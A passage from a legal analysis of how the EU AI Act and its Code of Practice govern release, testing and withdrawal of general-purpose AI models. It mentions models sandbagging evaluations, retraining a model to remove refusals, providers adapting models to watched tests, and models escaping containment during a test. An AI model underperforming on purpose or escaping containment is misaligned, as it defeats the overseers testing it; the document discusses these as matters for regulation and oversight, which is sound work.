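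Under the testing rules, testers need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and they must try at least as hard as a real attacker would to draw out dangerous abilities. They must also guard against the model underperforming on purpose. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most of these tests.

Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. The first applies if the company searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. The second applies if the new model is no more capable or risky than a "safe reference model". A model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as the reference even though nobody assessed it under the Code, provided the company knows it well and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. This rule is generous for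 minor models but should be of little use for a new flagship, which will normally score higher than anything released before the Code.

After the assessment, Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for whatever the tests may have missed. If the risks are not acceptable, the signatory must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. This is the closest the EU's rules for models come to banning release unless the signatory finds the risks acceptable.

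Each signatory to the Code decides whether to release a model using criteria it wrote itself. Suppose two companies develop equally capable models. One sets its limit at a model that gives biology students substantial help with a pathogen, and the other at a model that gives such help to trained virologists. The first company may have to stop while the second goes ahead, and both may be complying with the Code if they have justified their limits well enough.

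### The Model Report

The signatory explains its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report. The report sets out why the company considers the risks acceptable, under what conditions that reasoning would fail, and how it decided to proceed. It contains the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each, so that officials can interpret the scores themselves. It also describes the safeguards and their limitations, includes available reports from outside evaluators, and outlines the company's plans for developing the model further over the next six months. The company may black out passages only where national security law requires it.

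The report gives the Office far more information than a compute notice does, and the Office doesn't have to request it. But the deadline is weak. The signatory must give the Office access "by the time" it places the model on the market, so it can send the report on release day.

Measure 7.7 lets the company send the full report up to 15 business days late if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, the company must supply an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any developments that change the wider risk picture. It can leave the evaluation results and the outside evaluators' reports for the full report. For up to three weeks, the Office may have the company's conclusion without most of the evidence behind it, while customers are already using the model.

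The Code is stricter about later changes. If a company deliberately alters a model in a way that undermines the company's earlier reasoning, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before releasing the change. It then has five business days to share the update. For its most capable models, it must normally send a new report at least every six months.

### Who signed, and what the others must show

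Euronews (2025) reported 26 companies among the first signatories, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. The European Commission's list also includes Anthropic. Meta refused to sign, saying Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and, as TechInformed reported, called the rest "overreach". No Chinese company was on the original list.

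The gaps matter because the stopping rule and the Model Report are commitments under the Code and are not in the Act. Meta, which has released open-weight models, has made neither commitment.

A company that has not signed the Code still has every duty in Articles 53 and 55. It must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Under the Commission's guidelines, it should also report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them point by point with the Code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. The same applies to a company that opts out of a chapter, but only for that chapter, so xAI can rely on the Code for systemic risk but not for copyright.

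For signatories, enforcement focuses on whether they keep to the Code, and they may face lower fines. Signing brings no presumption of conformity, so Paul, Weiss goes too far in calling the Code "the only safe harbour that exists".

If companies feel strong pressure to follow the Code, it matters whether the Code adds duties that the legislators never adopted. In *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), on Verfassungsblog, Martin Ebers argued that the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) added such duties. His main example was a commitment to obtain outside assessments of systemic risk, including model evaluations, before release. He wrote that the Act requires adversarial testing but no independent outside assessment. He also objected to a measure on AI products that repeatedly produce copyright-infringing content. In his view, the Commission would exceed its powers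 by approving such a text through an implementing act. Critics now make essentially the same objection to the emergency power.

The final text partly addresses Ebers's objections. It requires outside evaluations of the model, whereas the draft, by his account, called for outside assessments of systemic risk as a whole. His main objection still applies, because outside evaluation is still the default, with exceptions. The copyright chapter also still commits signatories to reducing the risk of infringing output, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki.

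Ebers seems to be right about the Act. Recital 114 refers to testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing", which most naturally leaves the choice open. His conclusion about the Code is harder to accept, because companies are free not to sign it. He also assumed that an approved Code would give signatories a presumption of conformity, which it does not. If the Commission fined a non-signatory merely for testing its model in-house, the company would have a good defence. His practical worry is more convincing, because once the Commission asks non-signatories to measure themselves against the Code, it becomes the standard for them too.

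### From January to June

Suppose a developer's model passes 10^25 operations on Monday 11 January 2027, and the developer has scheduled its EU release for 15 June. The developer has signed the Code but has never had a model of this size, so it has no framework yet. It also did not foresee passing the threshold. If it had, its notice would have been due earlier. The table gives the latest permitted dates, ignoring public holidays.

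| Date | What the developer does | What the AI Office knows |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Passes the threshold | Nothing |
| 25 January | Notifies the Commission | The amount of computation and how the developer estimated it |
| 22 February | Adopts its risk framework | Nothing new |
| 1 March | Gives the Office the framework | The developer's risk criteria and general plans |
| 15 June | Releases the model and sends a full or interim Model Report | The reasons for release, and the test results if the report is complete |
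| 6 July | Sends the full report, if it used the delay | The test results and any available outside reports |

The developer has more to do in the spring than the table shows. If it advertises for outside evaluators for 20 business days and then gives them another 20 business days to test the model, it has to start advertising by about 20 April. It doesn't have to tell the Office about any of this until June.

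Most of the later entries apply only because the developer signed the Code. After the January notice, the Act itself doesn't require the developer to send the Office any more documents about the model's safety by a fixed date, except reports of serious incidents. The Office can read the public training summary on release day and request other documents.

Suppose an official finds the January notice worrying and sends the developer a list of questions. The developer has a duty to cooperate, but no rule requires it to delay release until the official has read the answers or is satisfied with them. Likewise, if the developer argued in January that its model poses no systemic risk and the Commission has not replied by June, the developer can still release the model on the planned day, provided it meets the duties for systemic risk while it waits. Articles 52, 53 and 55 impose no waiting period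 before release, and the Code makes the report due at release without adding time for anyone to read it.

In merger control, by contrast, the Commission can examine a full file while the companies wait. In the AI example, it has 141 days between notice and release, far longer than a first merger review, but for the first five weeks it has little more than a number to examine. It receives the evidence too late to review it before the release.

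The Office can narrow this gap by talking to the developer. In its guidelines, the Commission encourages "close informal cooperation" during training, partly so that models reach the market on time. A developer that wants to avoid a dispute after release may well show officials its test results beforehand. But it can decline, and the Office would then have to use its formal powers to demand documents, test the model or, in a serious case, seek restrictions.

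### Approval by the developer itself

The Code arguably turns the Act into an approval procedure in which the developer is both the applicant and the authority. It has most of the parts of a licensing scheme: criteria set in advance, a file of evidence, a decision, and a commitment not to proceed unless that decision is favourable.

In one respect the Code is weaker than the ordinary self-assessment behind a CE mark, because a signatory also writes the criteria and can revise them. If a model turns out to be more dangerous than the company's framework allows, the company might add safeguards or loosen the criteria. The Code requires it to record how and why it changed the framework and to give the Office the new version within five business days, but the company does not need the Office's consent.

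The Code offers some protection against a company approving its own models without proper scrutiny. A company can meet the rules on responsibility by assigning the monitoring of systemic risk to a senior executive who does not also run research or product development, and oversight to a board committee or an independent body. Outside evaluators also assess the model, and the Office gets their reports where confidentiality allows. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter's minimum standard "goes far beyond current industry practices". That counts in the Code's favour, though industry practice in 2025 was undemanding compared with a licensing requirement.

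The word "approval" is also misleading because it implies protection that the companies don't have. A licence gives its holder some protection because an authority has examined the product and approved it. When a signatory finds its own model acceptable, the Commission can still read the same report, disagree, and conclude that the company has breached Article 55.

For that to happen, somebody at the AI Office has to read the report critically and soon. The experts who chaired the chapter's drafting doubted there were enough people to do this. On the day the Code appeared, they called for the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the Act to grow to 200. They also wanted the Commission to recruit more like the British government's AI Security Institute, by using headhunters and offering technical experts much higher pay.

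## The Commission's power to demand documents and test a model

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose model and test the model, and a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The Act's definitions make it doubtful that the Commission can test a model that nobody in Europe can use yet, although press reports in August assumed that it could.

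### Documents, alerts and evaluations

The AI Office usually starts by talking to the provider. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes its technical discussions with providers as "a first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if these are not enough. The Act also lets the Office open a structured dialogue before it demands documents or access. The provider has no right to this dialogue, so the Office can go straight to a formal demand.

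*Article 91* (European Commission edition) lets the Commission request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider complies with the Act. For instance, it could ask how many employees can copy a model's weights, even if the company has never written the number down. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may reply on a company's behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

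A warning from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts the European Commission recruited to advise the AI Office, can also start an inquiry. Under *Article 90*, also in the European Commission's edition, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert needs a simple majority of the panel, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider if a third of its members support doing so.

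After an alert, the Commission may use its powers to look into the matter, but it does not have to. Before using them, it must inform the AI Board, a body of representatives from the member states.

*Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition, lets the AI Office test, or "evaluate," any general-purpose model to check whether its provider complies with the Act. The Office can do this only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It must consult the Board first but does not need the Board's consent.

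The second ground is considerably wider but applies only to models with systemic risk. The Office may evaluate such a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after an alert from the panel. It does not have to wait for an alert, request documents first or suspect the provider of breaking the law, so a provider whose documents are in order may still have to let the Commission test its model.

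The Commission can run the tests itself or appoint independent experts, either through an open call or directly from the scientific panel. Industry objected to direct appointment from the panel because the panel also issues alerts about models, so an expert who voted for an alert could end up testing the same model. The Commission kept the option. Few people can test these models, and excluding the panel would have left even fewer to choose from.

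### What evaluators may see

Article 92 says only that the Commission may request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". In Article 2 of its Implementing Regulation, the European Commission spells out what this may include:

- use of the model through an API
- internal access
- the source code
- the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
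- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running

The access may extend to everything the provider's own employees can access. The Commission can also set minimum technical requirements, such as how quickly the model must respond, so a provider cannot comply by offering a connection too slow for serious testing. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would record the testing, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation confidential and its results sound.

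The form of access can change what a test can find. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. With ordinary API access, a tester can't easily tell whether the model could answer if it didn't refuse. If the tester can work with the weights, they may be able to retrain the model to stop refusing and then ask again.

CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for computer, communications and internet companies, objected to a draft of these rules during the Commission's consultation. It called the access "unlimited" and wanted API access to be the preferred method, with deeper access only as a last resort. It said that giving officials the same access as employees would set "a dangerous precedent", and argued that switching off logs would conflict with the Article 55 duty to protect models with systemic risk against attack.

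Uuk (2026), the Future of Life Institute's head of European policy, argued in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that tests through an API alone miss some of the risks the Act is meant to address. He cited an April 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning deliberate underperformance by the model. Uuk concluded that testers could not have detected sandbagging without seeing the model's internal reasoning. He also supported the rule on logs, because a provider that can watch the tests might adapt its model to them.

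The METR example is good evidence against relying on an ordinary API, but weaker evidence for access to weights, because a provider could show evaluators a model's reasoning through a special interface without sharing the weights. The better argument for access to weights is that some tests require retraining the model or examining what happens inside it as it produces an answer.

CCIA Europe's legal argument is also only partly right. Article 92 does not rank the forms of access, and the condition that documents must first prove insufficient applies only to compliance checks, not to investigations of systemic risk. CCIA Europe's concern about security is more serious. A leading model's weights are a valuable target for theft, each additional person with access could leak them, and logs help a company identify a thief. The regulation reduces this risk but does not remove it. It allows only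 access appropriate to the evaluation's aims and does not require the provider to hand over a copy of the weights, so evaluators could work inside the company's own systems.

Uuk wanted the regulation to guarantee access to versions of a model without safeguards, as well as the version meant for customers. The final text does not mention such versions, but the clause on employees' access probably covers many of them, including the "helpful-only" versions that developers often give their staff.

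### Testing before release

In an August report on the new powers, Stan wrote that the Commission can now demand to evaluate models "before regional release". Article 92 does not explicitly grant or exclude this power. It does not state that a model must already be on the EU market, but it gives the Commission access to a "general-purpose AI model" and requires that model's "provider" to cooperate. A company that receives a demand for an unreleased model could reply that, under the definitions in Article 3, the model is not yet a general-purpose AI model and the company is not yet its provider.

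The Commission could answer that Article 52, on notification, already uses "provider" for a company that has yet to release its model. It could add that if some duties start during training, as it holds, officials would struggle to supervise them if they could not examine the model until release. This argument is plausible, but no court has ruled on it.

How strong the argument is depends on what the company has already done with the model.

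| Situation of the model | Can the Commission demand access to test it? |
|---|---|
| On the EU market | Yes, if one of the grounds in Article 92 applies |
| An unreleased update to a model on the EU market | Probably, if the update counts as the same model |
| In use by a few European customers before a public launch | Probably, because the developer has very likely placed it on the market already |
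| On sale only outside the EU | Doubtful |
| Finished, but not yet released anywhere | Disputed |
| Purely experimental, with no planned release | Probably not |

A model on sale only outside the EU best fits the phrase "before regional release". If a company already sells a model to thousands of American businesses, it can hardly claim that the model is still a prototype, so the exclusion for research is a poor defence. But the company has not placed the model on the EU market, so it can argue that it is not yet the model's provider. That argument should succeed if the company has no plans to launch in Europe. If it has announced a European launch for next month, the Commission has a better case, though it still depends on reading "provider" to include a company that is about to become one.

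The Commission's power to demand information is broader than its power to test models. Under Article 91 it can ask for whatever it needs to assess the *provider's* compliance, and a company that already sells one model in the EU is a provider. The Commission can ask such a company how it contains the models it is testing, because the answer is relevant to how the company manages risks generally. The Commission doesn't first have to settle whether the Act covers the unreleased model.

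Even where the Commission can test a model before release, Article 92 does not require the developer to delay the launch until the tests finish. Suppose a developer plans to launch on 15 June 2027 and the Commission demands access on 17 May. The developer takes a week to arrange it, and the tests last 20 business days, the minimum that the Code of Practice considers appropriate for most of a developer's own tests. The evaluators finish on 18 June, three days after the launch. To prevent the release, the Commission would have to use another power.

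The Commission can investigate particular models, but most releases could go ahead without it ever using that power. Stan's further claim that AI companies now face demands for "pre-release review" from both sides of the Atlantic is therefore overstated for the EU.

### The wait for Mythos

Before August 2026 the Commission could only ask for access, which could be slow. Anthropic had released Mythos, its most powerful model, only to a limited group because of concerns about the model's ability to hack into computer systems. Stan reports that the EU sought access for months before Anthropic agreed in June to share the model with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

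That same month, Pisonero Hernández reported for the news agency Agence Europe that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had said requests for information and, where necessary, access to models "will become mandatory" from August.

Anthropic's agreement came in June, but the EU did not announce until 10 September that ENISA had gained access, according to Boursorama's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos* (2026). By then the version was Mythos 5, and the New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported that the agency was already testing it.

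Anthropic had agreed to share the model before the Article 92 power existed, and that power belongs to the Commission, not ENISA, so this was not the first use of Article 92. It was also not a check before release, since Anthropic's chosen customers had the model first. The episode is better evidence of why the Commission wanted a compulsory power. A formal request must set a deadline, and a company can be fined for missing it, whereas nobody could fine Anthropic for delays under a voluntary arrangement.

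### The first formal requests

The Commission began with Article 91. On 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests, each titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes that the Office had been very cooperative until then. It now expected companies to have their documents ready, and it asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55.

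Virkkunen described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Not every such developer received these questions, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them.

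The Commission sent the copyright requests much more widely, to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions on copyright. A missing summary is an easy breach to establish, since officials need only check the company's website. Judging whether a company's defences against theft are good enough is much harder, and companies' answers will be of limited use unless somebody at the Commission can assess whether the defences they describe are good.

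Virkkunen gave the scientific panel further details on 9 October. Constantin reports that the security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. The summer's incidents had made this question topical.

The AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they volunteered insufficient. That finding alone would not permit a test to check compliance, because Article 92 requires that the information gathered under Article 91 be insufficient. If the companies' formal answers are also inadequate, that condition is met. For their models with systemic risk, the Commission could instead rely on the second ground, which does not have this condition.

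Some of the strongest supporters of strict enforcement were unimpressed by the requests. Soares quotes Uuk as calling the request for training summaries "a necessary first step" but adding that information requests alone "are not enough to enforce the AI Act".

### Fines for silence and refusal

Published accounts differ on the maximum fine for a company that refuses. Christoph puts it at 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million for ignoring an information request or denying access to a model, and at 3 per cent or €15 million for other breaches.

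The text of the Act contains no such distinction. Under *Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition, the maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it applies equally to:

- infringing the Act's relevant provisions
- failing to comply with a request for documents or information, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers
- failing to comply with a measure that the Commission requests
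- failing to give access to a model for an evaluation

The lower figures probably come from Article 99, which sets penalties of that size for misleading national authorities and notified bodies. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million for refusing to let the Commission test its model, but only up to €100 million under Christoph's figures. The 3 per cent limit exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million.

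These are maximums, and the Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It must also take account of how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and let the company respond before imposing a fine. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

It is less certain whether a company can be fined for ignoring a first request. According to Euractiv, the company risks a fine for not replying only after the Commission sends a second request. Article 101 mentions no second request. But the title "Simple request for information" recalls EU competition law, under which a company may leave a "simple request" unanswered without a fine, though it may not lie in reply. Only a formal decision makes an answer compulsory. Article 91 is similar in one respect, because it requires a request to mention the fines for bad answers but not any fines for failing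 to reply. Alternatively, the Commission may have chosen to be lenient at first, in which case it could later decide to fine a company after one unanswered request.

The Act is also weak against a company that keeps refusing. Other EU laws on large technology companies allow periodic penalty payments, which grow for as long as a company fails to comply. Article 101 mentions such payments but, as Uuk pointed out, sets no grounds for imposing them and no maximum amount. The final Implementing Regulation does not set them either. Article 92 also does not let officials enter a company's premises and take the access they want. A company that wanted to keep evaluators away from a new model could release it, argue about the definition of "provider" and, if it lost, pay a fine some years later.

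The Commission has five years to pursue the fine, starting from the breach or, if the breach continues, from the day it ends. Each formal request for information or access restarts the period, normally up to a limit of ten years.

### The people who would do the testing

When the powers took effect, the unit responsible for using them had 36 staff, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Pisonero Hernández's figures from June are similar, with about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff working on AI safety. The experts behind the Code's safety chapter had asked for 100, far more than the 36 or 40 reported.

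If ten companies have models with systemic risk, which is within the range those experts expected, 36 staff is fewer than four per company. Those staff have to read the company's framework and reports, check its answers to formal requests, follow up incidents and, if necessary, test a model that hundreds of its engineers may have worked on. The AI Office can probably manage only one or two thorough evaluations at a time, so it could not test every major model before release, even if the law clearly allowed it to.

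Outside experts could help, but many of the people who know how to test these models have worked for the companies that make them. Uuk criticised the draft regulation's independence criteria as weaker than those of the European Medicines Agency, which restricts experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. But because qualified testers are scarce, he proposed letting specialists move straight from AI companies into evaluation work until August 2028, with stricter rules on past ties after that.

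The Commission chose a looser rule with no end date. It must consider an expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, but these do not automatically disqualify the expert. Someone who worked for OpenAI in the spring could in principle test an Anthropic model for the Commission by the autumn. Anthropic could object in writing, but the Commission would decide whether the expert stays.

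## The power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model

Documents and tests only give the Commission information. If it decides that a model should not be on sale, it would ordinarily use *Article 93* (European Commission edition), which lets it request that a provider meet its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores the request, but it cannot take the model off the market itself. The power very probably covers a model that already has a few European customers, but probably doesn't cover one that has none.

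Judging by the spokesperson's statement in Stanciuc's report, the Commission had not used this power against OpenAI or Anthropic by 6 December 2026, even after the summer's break-ins.

### Three measures and their triggers

Article 93 begins with the words "Where necessary and appropriate, the Commission may request providers to" and then lists three kinds of measure.

Point (a) covers measures to comply with Article 53, on documentation and copyright, and Article 54, which requires most providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there. The Commission could use point (a) to ask a company for a missing training summary, but not for better protection against the theft of a model's weights, because that duty is in Article 55, which point (a) doesn't mention. The Commission could still fine the company for infringing Article 55.

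Point (b) partly makes up for this omission. It lets the Commission request measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". The Commission must therefore evaluate the model first and cannot rely on the provider's own documents alone, even if they show a serious risk.

Point (c) lets the Commission request that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". It doesn't say what must happen before the Commission can do so. Read literally, Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission can ask for a better filter under point (b), but not before it asks a provider to withdraw the model.

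Christoph treats the three points as a scale, on which the Commission would restrict or withdraw a model only "in the most extreme case". That is a sensible prediction, but Article 93 does not require the Commission to try the milder measures first.

*Recital 164*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, lists restriction, withdrawal and recall among the ways to make providers comply with their obligations. This suggests that the Commission must at least suspect a breach before it uses these powers. If so, it may be unable to use them against a dangerous model whose provider has met every duty. National authorities can act against a dangerous high-risk AI *system* even when its provider has complied, but Article 93 has no equivalent rule for models.

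Article 55 requires providers of the largest models to reduce systemic risks, so if one of these models remains very dangerous, its provider has probably not met that duty. Providers of smaller models have no such duty, so the Commission would find it harder to justify withdrawing a smaller model only because it was dangerous.

The words "necessary and appropriate" also limit point (c). Under the EU principle of proportionality, an authority must choose the least burdensome measure that would work. If a filter on questions about pathogens would remove the danger, withdrawing the model is not necessary. The Commission will often have to test the model to find out whether a filter would be enough, so in practice an evaluation will normally come before a withdrawal too. The main exception is a provider that refuses to let anyone test its model, since it would have little basis for objecting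 that the Commission acted without a test.

Others can press the Commission to act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's overview of enforcement, national authorities can ask it to use Article 93 when their own work requires it, and companies that build on a model can complain about its provider. If the scientific panel issues an alert, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

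### What the three words mean for a model

Withdrawal and recall are old terms in product law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Market Surveillance Regulation, defines withdrawal as any measure to stop a product in the supply chain from being made available, and recall as any measure to get a product back from its users. If a toaster catches fire, a withdrawal stops the sale of the remaining toasters and a recall brings back those already sold.

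Article 3 of the AI Act adapts the definitions of withdrawal and recall, but only for AI systems. Recalling a system includes disabling its use, presumably because software can't be physically returned. A court would probably apply the same meanings to models, since it would be strange for the words to change meaning within one law. But a provider could argue that legislators mentioned models in several other definitions and left them out of these two.

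The Act doesn't define "restriction". Its ordinary meaning would include limits on who may use a model, in which countries, and whether by download or only through an API.

| Measure | Model offered only through an API | Model with downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | The provider limits supply to certain customers, uses or countries | The provider limits new downloads from its own page |
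| Withdrawal | The provider stops supplying new customers and resellers | The provider removes the files from its own page |
| Recall | The provider cuts off existing customers | The provider asks users to delete their copies |

A partial restriction can lead a company to withdraw a model completely. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of the legal powers to halt AI, describes how the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A European restriction would be easier to carry out, because companies can block users by country and often launch products later in Europe than elsewhere.

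Anthropic restored full access on 1 July, after training a filter to block the method of bypassing its safeguards that had worried the government. Article 93 has no rule on how long a restriction lasts or what a provider must do to end it, so a provider would want the Commission to state both in the request.

Point (c) also applies only to supply on the market, as Perez notes. A company that withdrew a model could keep using it in-house, perhaps to help build the next one. Restricting supply would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the models escaped during a test. Better containment might have prevented it, but the Commission would have had to evaluate the model before requesting that under point (b).

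### A request with a fine behind it

Although measures under Article 93 are "requested", a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with one risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* (the law firm's copy of the official text) confirms that the legislators intended such failures to be punishable by fines.

Articles 91 and 92 explicitly require a provider to supply the information or access that the Commission requests, but Article 93 has no equivalent sentence requiring a provider to take the measures requested. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the duty to comply comes from Article 53(3), which requires providers to cooperate with the Commission. The omission probably makes little difference, because ignoring a requested measure is a separate ground for a fine under Article 101. Perez surveyed forty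 sets of AI rules from around the world and counts Article 93(1)(c) as the only binding power in any of them to halt a general-purpose model.

A provider could probably challenge a request in court without waiting for a fine. Since *IBM v Commission* (1981), the Court of Justice has decided whether a company can challenge an act by looking at whether it changes the company's legal position, whatever the act is called. But a challenge does not automatically suspend the request. The provider would have to comply in the meantime, persuade a judge to suspend the request, or risk the fine.

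A fine does not by itself stop a provider from selling a model. Suppose a provider has an annual turnover of €10 billion, a quarter of it from EU sales of the model that the Commission wants withdrawn. Those sales bring in about €48 million a week. The maximum fine is €300 million, or a little over six weeks of those sales, so the provider might keep selling if it cared only about this year's revenue.

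Most large companies would probably comply anyway. Business customers don't want to depend on a model that the Commission has asked its provider to withdraw, and the same officials supervise the company's other models. The Commission could also fine the company for the breach that led to the request, or make a second request and fine it again, though the company would object that this punished it twice. Fines are a much weaker threat against a developer with no assets in Europe, because national courts in the EU can enforce them but courts in China or the United States are unlikely to.

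Periodic penalty payments would put more pressure on a company that kept selling. Uuk contrasts the AI Act with two other EU laws, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which both let the Commission charge up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day of delay. For the company in the example, that would be up to about €1.4 million a day. At that rate, the total would pass the AI Act's maximum fine after 219 days and keep growing.

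The AI Act mentions periodic payments but gives the European Commission no power to impose them. The reference may be left over from another law that the drafters used as a template. The Commission repeated it in the Implementing Regulation, which sets time limits for imposing and collecting the payments.

Uuk wanted the Commission to supply the missing rules in that regulation. That would have been risky, because the Court of Justice held in *Könecke* (1984) that a penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis, and a passing reference to periodic payments hardly meets that standard. Parliament and the Council would probably have to amend the Act instead.

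### Models that are not yet on the market

Point (c) does not mention unreleased models. The argument that it covers them goes like this:

1. The Commission can request that a provider restrict the "making available" of a model.
2. Making available means any supply on the EU market, and placing on the market is the first such supply. So the first supply is among those that the Commission can ask a provider to restrict.
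3. A provider can only restrict the first supply before it happens.
4. Recital 164 lists restriction as a way to enforce providers' duties, and some of those duties arise before release.
5. The Commission can therefore ask a provider to hold back a model that it has not yet released.

Article 54 supports the fourth step. It requires providers from outside the EU to appoint their representative *before* they place a model on the market, and the Commission can enforce that duty under point (a) of Article 93. If a company became a provider only on the day of release, nobody would owe the duty when it had to be met.

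The definition of withdrawal gives some further support. It covers a system "in the supply chain", and the Act defines a distributor as a person in the supply chain other than the provider or importer, which implies that the provider is also in the supply chain. A developer might therefore be able to withdraw a finished model that is still on its own servers.

The first objection is that, under the definitions in Article 3, an unreleased model might not count as a general-purpose AI model and its developer might not count as a provider. Article 54 does use "provider" for a company that has not yet released its model, but a court may accept that loose use in a duty to appoint a representative and still insist on the strict meaning when the Commission wants to stop a company from selling its product. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires any limit on the freedom to conduct a business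 to be set out in the law itself.

Point (c) also seems to apply only to a model that is already being supplied. A provider cannot recall a model that nobody has, and restricting supply normally means reducing it, not preventing it from starting. Perez describes the rules for AI systems as letting national authorities "prohibit, restrict, withdraw or recall" a system that breaks them. Article 93 includes the other three verbs but omits "prohibit", which suggests that the legislators did not mean it to allow a complete ban.

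The Code of Practice draws a similar distinction. Its stopping rule, Measure 4.2, lists "not make the model available on the market" separately from restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. Experts drafted the Code, so its wording is some evidence that specialists see holding a model back as different from restricting it, though it cannot settle what the Act means.

On balance the objections are stronger, at least for a model that has never left its developer. Article 54 shows that the Act sometimes treats a company as a provider before release, but that only answers the objection about the word "provider". The Commission would still have to show that the unreleased model was a general-purpose AI model and that "restrict" could mean "do not start". The Commission would have the best chance of success if the model were finished and the company had announced a European launch date, because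 the company could then hardly describe the model as a prototype.

The Commission's position is much better if the developer releases the model in stages. The developer in the earlier example, which gives twelve European banks access before its public launch, has very probably placed the model on the market, so there is a provider, a general-purpose AI model and an existing supply. The Commission could request that the developer restrict the model to those twelve banks for now. This would keep the model from the public just as a block before release would, but legally it would be a restriction on a model already on the market. Developers tend to release their riskiest models in stages, so this may be the most useful application of point (c).

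Developers have an awkward incentive to release a model to everybody on the same day, because starting with a small group of European customers gives the Commission a firmer basis for stopping the wider launch. A developer that wants a small trial first could avoid this by running it outside Europe.

### Dialogue and binding commitments

Before it requests a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. During this dialogue, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can then make them binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Binding commitments are not available to providers of other models.

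Christoph compares this to EU competition law, in which companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour without the Commission finding that they broke the law. Such a settlement can spare the company a finding against it. The Commission can get a result in months and avoid having to defend a disputed reading of the Act in court.

Commitments might therefore be the most practical way to delay a release. A developer that feared a dispute over a new model could promise to limit it to a small group of customers until outside experts had finished testing it. The Commission has no clear power to impose this on an unreleased model, but it could accept the promise and make it binding. The developer would have to consent, and is more likely to do so if it believes the Commission would otherwise find some way to act.

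The AI Act is weaker than competition law when a company breaks a binding commitment. In a competition case, the Commission can fine the company up to 10 per cent of its turnover without proving the original breach of competition law. Article 101 of the AI Act lists four grounds for a fine, and breaking a binding commitment is not one of them. The closest ground is failing to comply with a measure "requested under Article 93", but the provider offered the commitment and the Commission did not request it.

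Under Article 6 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation, the Commission can reopen closed proceedings if a provider breaks its commitments or supplied misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. The Commission would then still have to prove an infringement. It would be safer to formally request the promised measures under Article 93, because the Commission could fine the provider for ignoring that request. Commitments can also reduce a provider's fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take them into account when setting the amount.

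### The provider's right to be heard

The Act does not set out a separate procedure for withdrawing a model. *Article 94*, in Mishcon de Reya's online edition of the Act, gives model providers the rights in Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation "mutatis mutandis", meaning with the necessary changes.

Article 18 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 gives a company three main protections:

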